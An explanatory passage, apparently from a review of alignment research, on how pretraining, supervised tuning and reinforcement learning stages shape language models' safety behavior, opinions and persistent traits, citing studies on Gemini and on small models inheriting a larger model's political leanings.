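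The two sets of models scored very similarly on a range of safety tests. The result surprised the researchers, who warn that it may not hold for other companies' models. For Gemini at least, it suggests that the later stages change safety-related behavior much less than you'd expect from their cost. Bhatia and colleagues similarly found that supervised tuning sets a model's opinions and that later stages usually don't change them. The Gemini result doesn't show that pretraining sets the behavior, because supervised tuning is part of post-training.

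A trait can be hard to remove even when we know which stage produced it. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* examines three traits that Gemini has after supervised tuning and other models lack, including negative emotion and confusion about the date. Deleting the training examples that display an unwanted trait often fails to remove it, and the paper considers seven possible reasons. Work by Liu and colleagues suggests how this could happen. They trained small models on a larger model's answers to ordinary tasks, with no questions about opinions, and the small models still picked up the larger one's political leanings.

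Liu and colleagues also included a form of reinforcement learning called GRPO, which samples several answers from a model and rewards the better ones. Training that ended with GRPO exaggerated the imbalance in the data least, but it was also less reliable at removing an opinion the model already had. For some models, no mixture of data could restore a balance. One likely reason is that a model with a very strong opinion gives the same answer nearly every time, so there is no better answer to reward. If this happens in larger models too, reinforcement learning would tend to preserve whatever earlier stages had made nearly certain.

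Marks and colleagues expect that much larger amounts of post-training could teach models behavior that no character in the pretraining data would show. They had not noticed this during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but their impression comes from working with the models, not from a controlled comparison. To test it, researchers would have to apply each of several full post-training procedures, including long reinforcement learning, to each of several base models, and repeat every combination with different seeds. The repeats would be essential because the seed accounted for more than half the variance in the one cross-tuning experiment that varied it.
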